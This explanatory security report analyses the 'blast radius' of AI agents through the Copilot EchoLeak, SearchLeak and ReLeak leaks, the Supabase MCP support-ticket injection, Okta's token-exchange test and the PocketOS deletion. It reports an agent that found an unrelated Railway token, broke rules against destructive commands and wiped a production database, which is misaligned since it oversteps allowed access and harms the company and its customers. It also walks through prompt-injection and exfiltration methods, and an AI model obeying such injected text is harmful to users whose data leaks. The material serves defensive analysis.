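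The analyst can test these channels safely by setting up a company-owned web server, having the agent produce a link or image whose address on that server contains a made-up word, and checking the server's log for that word. The analyst should repeat the test in each program that displays the agent's answers, because a phone app may load images that the desktop version blocks. If the word never appears, that is only weak evidence that the channel is closed. Aim Labs' first attempts to load an outside image also failed, and the team found the Teams service only after working through the approved domains.

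### Microsoft's fix and the leaks of 2026

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak privately in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces Microsoft's advisory of 11 June, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Microsoft also told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. Microsoft was well placed to check because it ran the servers that relayed the data, but the advisory lists only "No" for exploitation and doesn't describe how Microsoft checked.

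Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain situations. These changes make it harder for instructions to get in and data to get out, but they don't reduce what the user, and therefore Copilot, can read. Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such leaks by blocking the specific route the data took.

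Researchers soon found other ways to send data out. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack in which one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose a user's emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Taler (2026) adds in *SearchLeak* that the stolen emails could include the one-time codes that services send to confirm a login. An attacker who also had the user's password for another service could use such a code to log in there, so the damage might extend beyond Microsoft's products.

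Severity scores don't reflect this reach well. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. SearchLeak exposed much the same kinds of data, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a score of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores also factor in how easy an attack is and whether the victim has to do anything, and they don't depend on how many files a particular company has overshared.

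The EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, they worked through an email that the user did not have to read. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data could leave through an image address, a saved file link or code, and that a documented sandbox block on outbound traffic had failed. Microsoft patched the attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no exploitation.

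One of these exits was probably visible in 2025. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image request reached the attacker through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing was already on the list of approved image domains that Ravia published with EchoLeak. An analyst who checked what each domain on that list could fetch or forward might have found the problem earlier.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in a pessimistic conclusion. Still, a company that recorded "no way to send" after the 2025 fix would have been wrong at least twice in 2026. It would have avoided those errors by recording that Copilot could leak everything the user can read, through an exit the company may not know about.

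### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Listing every channel an agent can send data through takes time. Two simpler tests, which look for dangerous combinations of capabilities, help an analyst decide which agents to examine first.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content, have the agent collect the private data, and receive it through the external channel. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely.

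Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. It gives an agent three possible properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session. If it needs all three, it should be supervised, such as by a person approving its actions. Property C covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as sending a message.

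EchoLeak had all three parts of the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. Copilot could read private mail and files, strangers could send it text, and the displayed image gave it a way to communicate. But an analyst working from the tool list would have missed the image and concluded that Copilot passed both tests. The table compares this result with three hypothetical agents, none of which can send anything.

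| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, judged by its tools | Not flagged | Not flagged (A and B) |
| Copilot, with image loading counted | Flagged | Flagged (A, B and C) |
| Reads strangers' mail and can delete customer records | Not flagged | Flagged (A, B and C) |
| Reads only staff documents and can delete customer records | Not flagged | Not flagged (B and C) |
| Reads comments on a public forum and can delete posts | Not flagged | Not flagged (A and C) |

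The third row shows the main weakness of the trifecta. An attacker could use that agent to destroy the company's records without sending any data out. Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that his test covers only data theft, and credits Meta's rule with filling that gap.

Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks that its rule doesn't address. The agent in the fourth row reads nothing from strangers, but it could misread a request and delete the wrong records. A stored credential that can delete production data, like the one at the software company PocketOS, is dangerous even without an attacker.

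Willison noticed the problem in the last row soon after praising the rule. In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), he objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input plus the power to change state as safe, though the pair can do harm without private data. A hostile comment could get the forum's agent to delete years of posts. Meta could reply that the forum is a "sensitive system", which would give the agent property B as well, but then the result would depend on what the analyst calls sensitive. Willison conceded that adding an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity.

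An agent that can't send or change anything can still do harm through a person who trusts it. Suppose an attacker's email gets Copilot to give the wrong bank account number for a supplier, and the user pays it. Copilot has properties A and B but has not used C, because the user made the payment. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, which may be true of most wrong answers but not of one that leads a user to pay the wrong account.

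The phrase "within a session" can also mislead, because some agents keep memories between sessions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, an August 2026 leak that used malicious links and planted false information in Copilot's persistent memory. An agent might read a stranger's text on Monday, store an instruction from it, and follow it on Tuesday in a session that contains only trusted documents. Tuesday's session appears to have no untrusted input if the analyst judges it alone, so the analyst has to count the memory written on Monday as untrusted input.

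Meta's suggestions for removing a property are more useful for Copilot than its fallback of human approval. A user can approve an email before it goes out, but in EchoLeak the data left when the answer appeared on screen, so the user had nothing to approve. Meta's example of a travel assistant has a better control: the assistant may visit only addresses supplied by trusted sources, never one it has constructed itself. A Copilot interface with this rule for images and links would have blocked EchoLeak's address, even though it pointed to an approved Microsoft service. Keeping strangers' mail out of Copilot's searches would also work, but then Copilot couldn't summarise a customer's complaint.

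Neither test measures how much an attacker could take. The chief executive's Copilot gets the same result as a trainee's, although the chief executive's can read the board's papers and the trainee's can read mostly training material. Two companies with identical software also get the same result, even if one has 50 overshared files and the other has 50,000. Meta says its rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it, so a company still has to check what each user can open.

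## A Supabase assistant and an Okta test: service accounts against user tokens

Copilot reads with its user's permissions, but many other agents connect through a service account, which may have access to much more than the person asking the questions does. In 2025 a security company demonstrated the danger on an agent connected to a Supabase database, and in 2026 Okta ran a related test on a finance server. In both cases, what the agent could access depended on whose permissions it used.

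### A hostile support ticket

Supabase hosts databases for app developers. In April 2025 it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools. With it, a developer can let a coding assistant list a database's tables and run commands in SQL, the language most databases use.

That summer General Analysis, an AI security company, published an attack on this setup. Willison (2025) quotes the main steps in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. A customer has addressed one of them to the assistant, telling it to open the integration_tokens table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The assistant may take this as part of the developer's request and do it.

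The customer could not have opened that table directly, because the database used row-level security. This is a feature that decides which rows of a table each user can see or change, using rules called policies. For a table of support messages, a policy might allow access only where the customer number on the row matches the customer who has signed in. If customer 17 asks for every message with the command

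`select * from support_messages`

the database runs it as though the customer had typed

`select * from support_messages where customer_id = 17`

Supabase's *Row Level Security* describes policies as a WHERE clause added to every query. The database adds the clause itself, so the policy still applies if a customer skips the app and queries the database directly.

PostgreSQL, the database system behind Supabase, first checks whether the requester's role (a named set of database permissions) may perform the operation on the table at all. If so, the policies then limit which rows the requester can access.

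Supabase's service_role gets through both checks because it has full access to the tables and the policies don't apply to it. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, policies also don't apply to superusers or to any role with the BYPASSRLS attribute. Such roles are useful for ordinary jobs. For example, a nightly program that adds up all customers' orders would get the wrong total if it could read only one customer's rows. Supabase tells developers to keep the role on their own servers, where users can't get at it.

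In the demonstration, the assistant connected with this role. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a blog post from a company that sells access controls, lists the three identities involved:

| Who | Database role | What the role allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (the attacker) | anon | Creating their own ticket and messages |
| Support worker | A limited support role | Reading and answering tickets, but no sensitive tables |
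| Developer's assistant | service_role | Any SQL command on any table |

An employee whose job was to read tickets could not open the integration_tokens table, but an assistant reading the same tickets for a developer could. The attacker only had to name the table, and one who didn't know the name could have told the assistant to list the tables first.

The assistant had no tool for sending messages. Instead, it added a row containing the tokens to the support_messages table, and the attacker read them by opening the ticket. The ticket was a shared-place send channel, and the database allowed this because customers are supposed to see the messages on their own tickets. Pomerium notes that the attack violated no database permissions. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has more authority than an attacker and uses that authority on the attacker's behalf.

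The blast radius extended far beyond the one table. With service_role, the attacker could have copied, changed or deleted customer records throughout the database. Integration tokens also tend to give access to other companies' services, so an analyst would have to trace what those tokens could reach before determining the extent of the damage.

### Supabase's reply

Supabase responded in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, which states that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP and that the problem affects any tool that lets a model query private data. The company denies that MCP "bypasses" row-level security but concedes that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges.

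That denial is hard to reconcile with Supabase's documentation, which uses the word "bypasses" for this role. Both descriptions are defensible, because PostgreSQL did apply its rules and one of those rules exempts such a role. The assistant could read every row either way, so the choice of word doesn't change the blast radius.

Supabase had already added a read-only mode, a way to limit the server to one project, and a way to switch off groups of tools. Willison notes that Supabase's documentation recommended the first two at the time of the attack. Read-only mode would have stopped this theft, because the assistant could not have written the tokens into the ticket. But the assistant could still have read them, and could have leaked them through another channel if it had one.

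These options are parameters in the address the assistant uses to connect, so an analyst has to check how a company has set them. Supabase's instructions for the server warn that leaving out the project parameter gives the assistant access to every project in the organisation. The parameters also limit only requests that include them, so an attacker who steals a token with the developer's full access can avoid the limits by leaving them out.

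Supabase also tried to protect the model from prompt injection by wrapping query results in warnings against following instructions found in the data. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are more vulnerable to injections. The company concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice became to keep agents away from production data and give them test databases instead.

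This is good advice, but Supabase admits that many of its customers won't follow it. Its post describes people who build apps alone with AI assistants, work directly on the live database and have no security team to stop them. The post also recommends approving each tool call by hand, which would probably catch a query for integration_tokens when the developer had asked about tickets, but it warns that people get tired of approving calls.

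### Changes to Supabase's tokens

The credentials took longer to fix. In October 2025 the company launched a hosted version of its MCP server that let developers sign in through OAuth instead of pasting in a token. Supabase (2025) acknowledged in the announcement that developers could only grant an assistant all permissions or none.

Developers could also connect with a personal access token, which until August 2026 carried all of its owner's permissions. Supabase (2026) then began testing tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions, though at first these did not work with the MCP server. They now do, and Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* describes them as the default in its dashboard. The page lists the permission each MCP tool requires. A token that can only read logs, for example, can't deploy code.

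These tokens can grant some or all of the permissions the owner's account has, but no others. Developers can still create the older type, which covers every project the owner belongs to, including projects created after the token. So the blast radius of an agent using the older type can grow even if nobody changes the agent's settings.

Even a narrow token would solve only part of the original problem. Its permissions apply to services such as the database or the logs, and the database permission can't be limited to particular tables or rows, so an assistant that can run SQL on the project can still query integration_tokens unless the database role behind the connection prevents it. A token's limits also don't apply to someone who connects with the database password.

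In the list, the tool that runs SQL requires only the read-only database permission, although SQL commands can also write. An analyst should test whether a token with only that permission can add a row to a test table.

Supabase's September plans included a different kind of server that applies an app's existing permissions and row-level policies. The company now offers one for connecting an app's own users. If the assistant had connected through such a server with the support worker's role, the database would have refused the request for integration_tokens, however convincing the ticket was.

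### Exchanging one token for another

To limit an agent to what its user is allowed to do, the software has to pass the user's identity to the service that holds the data. The user signs in to the agent, which then calls a finance system or a database. But if the agent just forwards the user's original token, every service along the way receives a credential that may also work elsewhere.

An on-behalf-of exchange avoids this. The agent sends the user's token to an authorization server, which returns a new token for the next service. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to do this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, approved the document.

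Suppose an engineer called Charlie asks a pay assistant what he earns. The assistant's request to the authorization server contains these main fields:

| Field | Purpose | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject token (required) | Identifies the person the request is for | Charlie's sign-in token |
| Actor token (optional) | Identifies whoever will use the new token | The assistant's own token |
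| Audience (optional) | Names the service where the new token should work | The finance server |
| Scope (optional) | Lists the permissions requested | Reading Charlie's own salary |

If the authorization server agrees, it returns a token whose main contents might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "charlie",
  "act": { "sub": "pay-assistant" },
  "aud": "finance-server",
  "scope": "Salary:Read:Self"
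}
```

The `sub` field names the subject, Charlie, and `act` names the assistant acting for him. The `aud` field names the intended audience, so a mail server should reject this token if a thief tries it there. The scope allows reading one salary. A real token also has an expiry time and usually a digital signature, which lets the finance server detect any change to the other fields.

When a client names several audiences and several scopes, Jones and colleagues define this as a request for every scope at every service. An agent that asks for "read" and "delete" at three services is asking for six permissions, even if it only needs to delete at one of them.

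The exchange also affects how long an attacker can keep access. Under the standard, the new token has no lasting link to the old one, so cancelling Charlie's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens the assistant obtained with it. Short lifetimes reduce this problem. One of the standard's example tokens lasts 60 seconds, and another lasts an hour.

The authorization server should also check which program is requesting a token. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. The stolen token's credential reach then includes everything the server would issue in exchange for it.

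### Impersonation and delegation

The standard allows two kinds of result. In impersonation, the new token names only Charlie, and the finance server can't distinguish the assistant's requests from his. In delegation, the token names both Charlie and the assistant, as in the example above. A request without an actor token can only produce impersonation.

Delegation lets investigators tell from the log whether Charlie changed a salary himself or the assistant did it for him. The finance server can also treat the two differently, perhaps by letting people but not agents change salaries. But naming the assistant in the token doesn't by itself limit what it can do, because a server that ignores the `act` field will give the assistant the same access under either kind of token.

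Agents sometimes call other agents, and the standard lets a token record this by nesting one `act` field inside another. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to ignore earlier actors, which are recorded only as history.

Companies don't all write these tokens the same way. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed addition to the standards, that existing standards provide the pieces but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person. An analyst therefore can't assume that every service will check both the agent's and the person's rights when a token names both.

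### What Okta's finance server allowed

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, tested an exchange like Charlie's in June 2026. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a finance server with three scopes: reading your own salary, reading everyone's, and changing anyone's. Three invented employees had different rights to these scopes. Each employee's agent requested the first scope, then the first two, then all three.

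Okta ran the requests with two setups, keeping the employees, their groups and the finance server's policies the same in both. In the first, Okta registered the agent as a service app, Okta's term for software with its own identity and permissions, and the agent used an on-behalf-of exchange. In the second, the agent had a separate identity in the company directory and used Cross-App Access, a newer method that Okta helped write.

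| Employee | Own rights | Most the service app obtained | Most the agent identity obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, engineer | Read his own salary | Read and change every salary | Read his own salary |
| Alice, pay planner | Read every salary | Read and change every salary | Read every salary |
| Bob, finance chief's office | Read and change every salary | Read and change every salary | Read and change every salary |

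The first setup granted all nine requests, including three that exceeded the employee's rights. The second refused those three and granted the other six. Bob's requests were a useful control because he was entitled to everything, so his agent could not exceed his rights.

The authorization server in the first setup checked whether the service app could have the scopes it requested, but not whether the employee, Charlie, could. The token it issued gave access to the whole company's salaries and had Charlie's address in the subject field. An analyst who saw the address might easily conclude that the token allowed only what Charlie was allowed to do. To find the mistake, the analyst would have to compare the token's scopes with Charlie's rights.

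In the second setup, the agent first received a signed statement naming Charlie, itself and the scopes it had requested, which still included permission to read every salary. The agent then presented the statement to the finance server's authorization server, which compared the request with Charlie's rights and refused all of it, including the part he was allowed. A full refusal is slightly inconvenient when an agent asks for too much by accident, but it leaves a clear error for the security team to investigate.

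Okta blames the service app and recommends an alternative that is among its own products. The test doesn't fully support that diagnosis. *RFC 8693* lets each authorization server's policy determine whether to issue a token, so a server could use the ordinary exchange and still refuse scopes that the user doesn't have. The finance server could also have checked Charlie's rights before showing him anyone else's pay. The test does show that a company can use an on-behalf-of exchange, get a token that names the right user, and still have a privilege escalation.

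Okta's agents asked for the extra scopes without anyone hijacking them. Whether a hijacker could do the same depends on how the developers built the agent. If the model can choose the scopes, the hijacker can request all three. If ordinary code always requests Charlie's own salary and the model can't influence the exchange, the tool reach is one salary, but the credential reach is still the entire payroll.

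### The rule for effective permission

These cases fit a short rule. Let *S* be the scopes an app has received, *U* the user's own rights, and *G* the permissions an administrator has granted to the app itself. With a delegated token that the services check properly, the effective permission is

*E* = *S* ∩ *U*,

meaning only what appears in both sets. With an app-only token, which doesn't represent any user, it is

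*E* = *G*.

For Charlie, *U* contains only his own salary, so *E* should never include more than that. In Okta's first setup, the token looked delegated, but the authorization server treated it as app-only, so *E* was everything in *G*. The Supabase assistant was also working for a particular developer, but the database applied the rights of service_role.

Red Hat, a company that sells business software, proposes adding the agent's own limits. An administrator decides what each agent may access, and a policy engine outside the agent allows a request only if both the user and the agent have the right. If *A* is the set of things the agent may access, the rule becomes

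*E* = *S* ∩ *U* ∩ *A*.

In Red Hat's demonstration, a user with rights to finance and administration documents could open three of five documents on his own. When he used a summarising agent with rights to finance and engineering documents, the agent could open only the financial report and a public document, because finance was the only access right they shared. The agent could not use its engineering rights because the user lacked them, and he could not open the administration document through the agent.

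The extra limit helps only if *A* is small. Red Hat's demonstration also includes a reviewing agent with access to every department. A user working through that agent would keep all their rights, so hijacking it would expose everything the user can open.

Red Hat's sample tokens also reverse the roles in *RFC 8693*, putting the agent in the subject field and the user in the actor field. When one agent hands a task to another, the user becomes a nested, earlier actor. Red Hat's policy engine still checks the user's rights, but a service outside Red Hat's system that follows the standard would ignore them, so it would no longer limit access to the intersection of the agent's and user's rights.

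### When a user token is safer

Suppose a company with 200 employees sets up an assistant that answers questions about annual leave. It could use each person's own token, or a service account that can read only the table of leave balances. An ordinary employee can open only their own personnel file, while the head of human resources can open all 200.

| Who is using the assistant | With that person's token | With the narrow service account | With the overlap of the two |
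|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | One full personnel file | 200 leave balances | One leave balance |
| Head of human resources | 200 full personnel files | 200 leave balances | 200 leave balances |

When an agent uses an ordinary employee's user token, a hijacker is kept away from other people's information. A service account can expose far more, as at the furniture shop, where it could open 50,000 customer records when the worker needed 300. With a user token, the agent's access also changes when the employee changes jobs. If an employee leaves the finance team and loses access to its files, any agent limited to the employee's current rights loses access too.

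*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes organisations that give every employee the same token for an MCP server. One compromised laptop exposes the whole organisation's token, and replacing that token means changing everyone's settings. The logs record every action under the same identity, so investigators can't tell whose agent did what.

User tokens do less to limit the damage when an attacker takes over the software that runs the agent rather than a single conversation. If that software stores tokens for all 200 employees, the attacker can use every one of them, including the head of human resources', so the blast radius is the combined rights of everyone who has connected. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) recommends keeping the long-lived refresh tokens in a separate vault and giving the agent a short-lived token for each operation. Auth0 belongs to Okta and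 sells such a vault, but the reasoning is sound as long as the attacker can't keep requesting tokens from the vault.

### When a narrow service account is safer

For the head of human resources, the service account is the better choice. A hijacker would get 200 leave balances, which would be embarrassing, but no salaries or medical notes. The same applies to system administrators and chief executives, whose tokens may give access to almost everything in a company. In the Supabase demonstration, replacing service_role with a token that carried all the developer's own rights might have changed very little, because developers often have full access to the databases they build.

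OAuth scopes can limit what a powerful user's token allows, but often not enough. In Auth0's example, a user wants an agent to see contact details for the accounts she is working on, but nothing held for legal reasons. Few products offer a scope that narrow, so she grants access to all her contacts, and the grant remains in force during later tasks that don't need it.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, favours tying permissions to particular actions rather than to the user's identity. A service account can work this way if its owner keeps its permissions narrow. For the support tickets, a developer could create a database role that can only read the tickets table. With that role, the hostile instruction would have failed regardless of who was using the assistant.

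The tools should be narrow as well. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* criticises official servers that offer a general tool for running SQL, such as the one from the data storage company Snowflake, and recommends separate tools for specific uses. A tool that returns the ten newest tickets lets a hijacker do much less than one that accepts any query.

When a row-level policy hides a row from such a role, PostgreSQL usually returns an empty result without an error. An attempt to change the hidden row can therefore appear to succeed while changing nothing, so Supabase recommends checking afterwards that the row is intact. The tester should also query any views, which are saved queries that behave like tables. By default, views bypass the policies on their underlying tables, so a role that can't read a customer's row directly may be able to read it through a view.

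Okta and Auth0 object that service accounts suit ordinary software because its code is fixed, while an agent decides what to do as it goes and may take instructions from an attacker. An account that can issue refunds is fairly safe when used by a program that only refunds cancelled orders, but not when used by an agent that might refund anything. This is a good argument against giving agents the broad service accounts that companies already have, but a much weaker one against an account that can only read leave balances, since an attacker could do nothing else with it.

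A service account doesn't identify the person behind a request. An investigator who finds "leave assistant opened 200 balances" in the log can't tell from that entry whose session the attacker used. The company can have the agent's software record the user's name with each request, but that record is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. Delegation with a token that names both the user and the agent is better for tracing requests. If the rights of both are enforced, it also gives the smallest reach in every row of the leave example.

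That combination needs a user, but some agents run without one, such as an agent that checks stock levels overnight. Red Hat's system refuses all access when no user is involved, so it would block this agent. Such agents need their own identity, either a service account or the execution role that a cloud platform assigns to the software it runs. The company has to keep that identity's permissions narrow because no user's rights will limit them.

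The Supabase ticket exploited a gap that remains even when an agent is limited to the permissions it shares with its user. A customer wrote the instruction, but the assistant carried it out with a developer's authority. A stricter design would process each ticket with no more rights than its author has, so that a customer's text could never cause anything the customer couldn't do alone. The assistant would then struggle with useful work such as comparing a complaint with other customers' reports. For companies that run their own models, Supabase suggests a less restrictive design called CaMeL, in which one model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools, and another plans the actions without reading that text.

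## PocketOS: a stored token that could delete production data

At PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, an agent deleted the company's live database without any attacker involved. It used a token that it had found in a file and that nobody had given it. In the Supabase demonstration, by contrast, the assistant misused a credential that a developer had given it.

### What the agent did

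PocketOS was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. When it found that some login credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage attached to a service, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

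The agent needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live production database with customers' bookings. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The request contained the volume's ID but didn't name an environment. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the ID. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model generates such explanations after the event. The explanation is consistent with Railway's published code, in which one volume can have a separate instance in each environment, but neither company has said whether that is how a staging task reached production.

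On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of these renters. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them. On Monday, Railway told Crane it had recovered the data, apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

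### Why a mistake gets the same analysis as a hijack

Railway's server checked the token and carried out the request. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the server treated the request exactly as it would one from a deployment script. The server could not distinguish between requests from an engineer, an agent that had misjudged its task, and an agent following instructions hidden in a web page.

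An analyst who assumed a hijack would therefore have found this outcome in advance, because the agent could run commands on a developer's machine, the machine held a Railway token, and the token could delete production volumes. The analyst wouldn't have needed to predict why the agent would use the token, whether because of a credential mismatch or for any other reason.

Crane reports that Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's project rules both barred the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Blast radius analysis doesn't count such rules as limits on what an agent can do, and this agent broke them without being hijacked. A single incident can't show how often agents break such rules, since people rarely write about the times agents follow them.

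PocketOS lost one volume, but the same token could have deleted every volume in the account. An attacker would probably also have copied the bookings before deleting anything. The damage from an accident is therefore a poor measure of the blast radius.

### What the token was for and what it allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, through Railway's command-line program. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab confirms that the token was scoped to the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers.

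Abdelwahab lists Railway's four kinds of access from broadest to narrowest. The descriptions below come from Railway's *Public API* and *Scopes & User Consent*.

| Credential | Where it works | Could it have deleted the production database? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if the production system was in that workspace |
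| Project token | One environment of one project | Probably, if made for production; it should not if made for staging |
| OAuth access | Workspaces or projects the user selects, with the rights of a viewer, member or admin | Yes for an admin of that workspace; no for a viewer; a member's token would need testing |

The ranking isn't strict, because an OAuth grant with admin rights over a workspace reaches much more than a project token. OAuth adds a consent screen where the user picks the projects, and access tokens that expire after an hour, although an app can also ask for a refresh token.

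Railway's three ordinary token types limit where the holder can act, but not which kinds of action the holder can take. To manage the domains of production services, Crane needed a token that worked in production, and the narrowest one was a project token for that environment. Railway's documentation lists no rule that would stop such a token from deleting the environment's volume. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not the database the company lost. An engineer could check by creating a project with an empty volume and trying to delete the volume with a project token.

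The OAuth scopes don't include one for domains either. The permission that Crane thought he had granted did not exist.

A company can get closer to it, though clumsily, by inviting an extra user with a limited role and creating the token from that user's account. This follows from a reply in the Railway forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, where mariocodesforfun asked whether tokens could be read-only and was told that a token inherits its user's rights in the workspace. In the rule for effective permission, *E* = *S* ∩ *U*, a Railway account token sets *S* to everything, so only the user's rights, *U*, limit what the token can do, and a founder's rights probably limit it very little.

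### Crane's account and Railway's

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be scoped by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has the unrestricted access of an administrator account. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed, but that the screen for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

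Crane was wrong about environments, since a project token works in only one, but was right about operations. Railway was right that narrower tokens existed, but calling one of them "the right scope" overstates how limited it was, because none of them separated managing domains from deleting data.

They agree about the interface, and Railway's documents support them. To create a token for one workspace, a user selects that workspace from a menu. Selecting "No workspace" creates an account token, which works in all of the user's workspaces, but someone in a hurry could easily mistake it for the option with the least access. When Railway (2026) introduced its OAuth login three months before the incident, it described customers creating tokens by hand and having to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions." Abdelwahab promised another look at the design, but the current documentation still describes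 the "No workspace" option.

The two accounts also differ on the backups. Crane reported that they had disappeared with the volume, which was a reasonable conclusion, since Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for events such as a fire in a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the data.

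Customers had little reason to count on those offsite copies. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a support thread about data lost in March 2026, a Railway employee told a customer that the company did not keep automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. The employee may have meant only backups that customers can request. Either way, Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. An analyst at PocketOS would have been right to class the deletion as irreversible, because PocketOS couldn't plan around copies that it didn't know about and couldn't restore itself.

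### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API did not

Railway built its undo period for people who click on the wrong thing. Railway (2025) began holding deleted projects for 48 hours in March 2025, after customers kept writing in to say they had deleted one by accident. Railway's *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) extended this to volumes that August. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains what happens when somebody deletes a volume in the dashboard:

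1. The dashboard saves the deletion as a staged change, which the user can review before applying it.
2. The server checks that the user may access the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if it is switched on.
3. Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators.
4. If nobody cancels within that time, Railway destroys the volume.

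The code behind step 3 deletes the volume at once if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if the user or the staged change's ID is missing. The agent called the API command volumeDelete, which skips the staged change, and that is probably why no delay applied. Railway's staff confirmed the difference between the two routes when a customer, sungkhum, asked about it in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Abdelwahab writes that deployment scripts had always relied on the API carrying out commands immediately.

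So the protection covered only deletions made through the dashboard. The furniture shop's $200 refund limit had the same weakness, because it existed only in the refund tool. An analyst who tested the dashboard would have seen a confirmation step, an email and two days to change their mind, but none of these applied to an agent with a token and a shell.

Within a week of the incident, Railway made API deletions wait 48 hours too (*Changelog #0288*). The token can still delete every volume in the account, but the deletion can now be undone during the wait. This change reduced the blast radius without removing a permission, and legitimate scripts that delete volumes still work.

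A request limit, which helped with the shop's refunds, would not have helped here because the agent needed only one request. Railway already limits Pro plan customers to 10,000 requests an hour.

Crane wanted something stricter, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't meet that standard because an agent can type it. Approval by text message would meet it if the agent can't read the messages, but it would also block scripts that run unattended at night.

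The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A volume deleted at five on Friday afternoon is gone for good at five on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers depended on the database, but a company might not miss an archive for weeks. Even if somebody notices in time, the live system stays broken until they restore the volume.

The delay protects less against an attacker than against a mistake. It doesn't prevent copying or cover every way of destroying data. In May 2026, after muckenhammer-create (2026) reported a lost database in *Production Data Loss*, Railway's support explained that the 48 hours apply to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones. An attacker who knew this would wipe the volume instead. Abdelwahab's code also lets a later signal "cancel or override" a scheduled deletion, and he doesn't explain who may send an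 override. If the stolen token could send one, the delay would protect only against accidents.

### Keeping a backup out of reach

Unlike the furniture shop's backups, Railway's ordinary backups are within reach of a credential that can destroy the data. Railway warns in its PostgreSQL guide that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against loss of the volume. For that, it recommends logical dumps, which are files containing the database's contents in a form another server can load.

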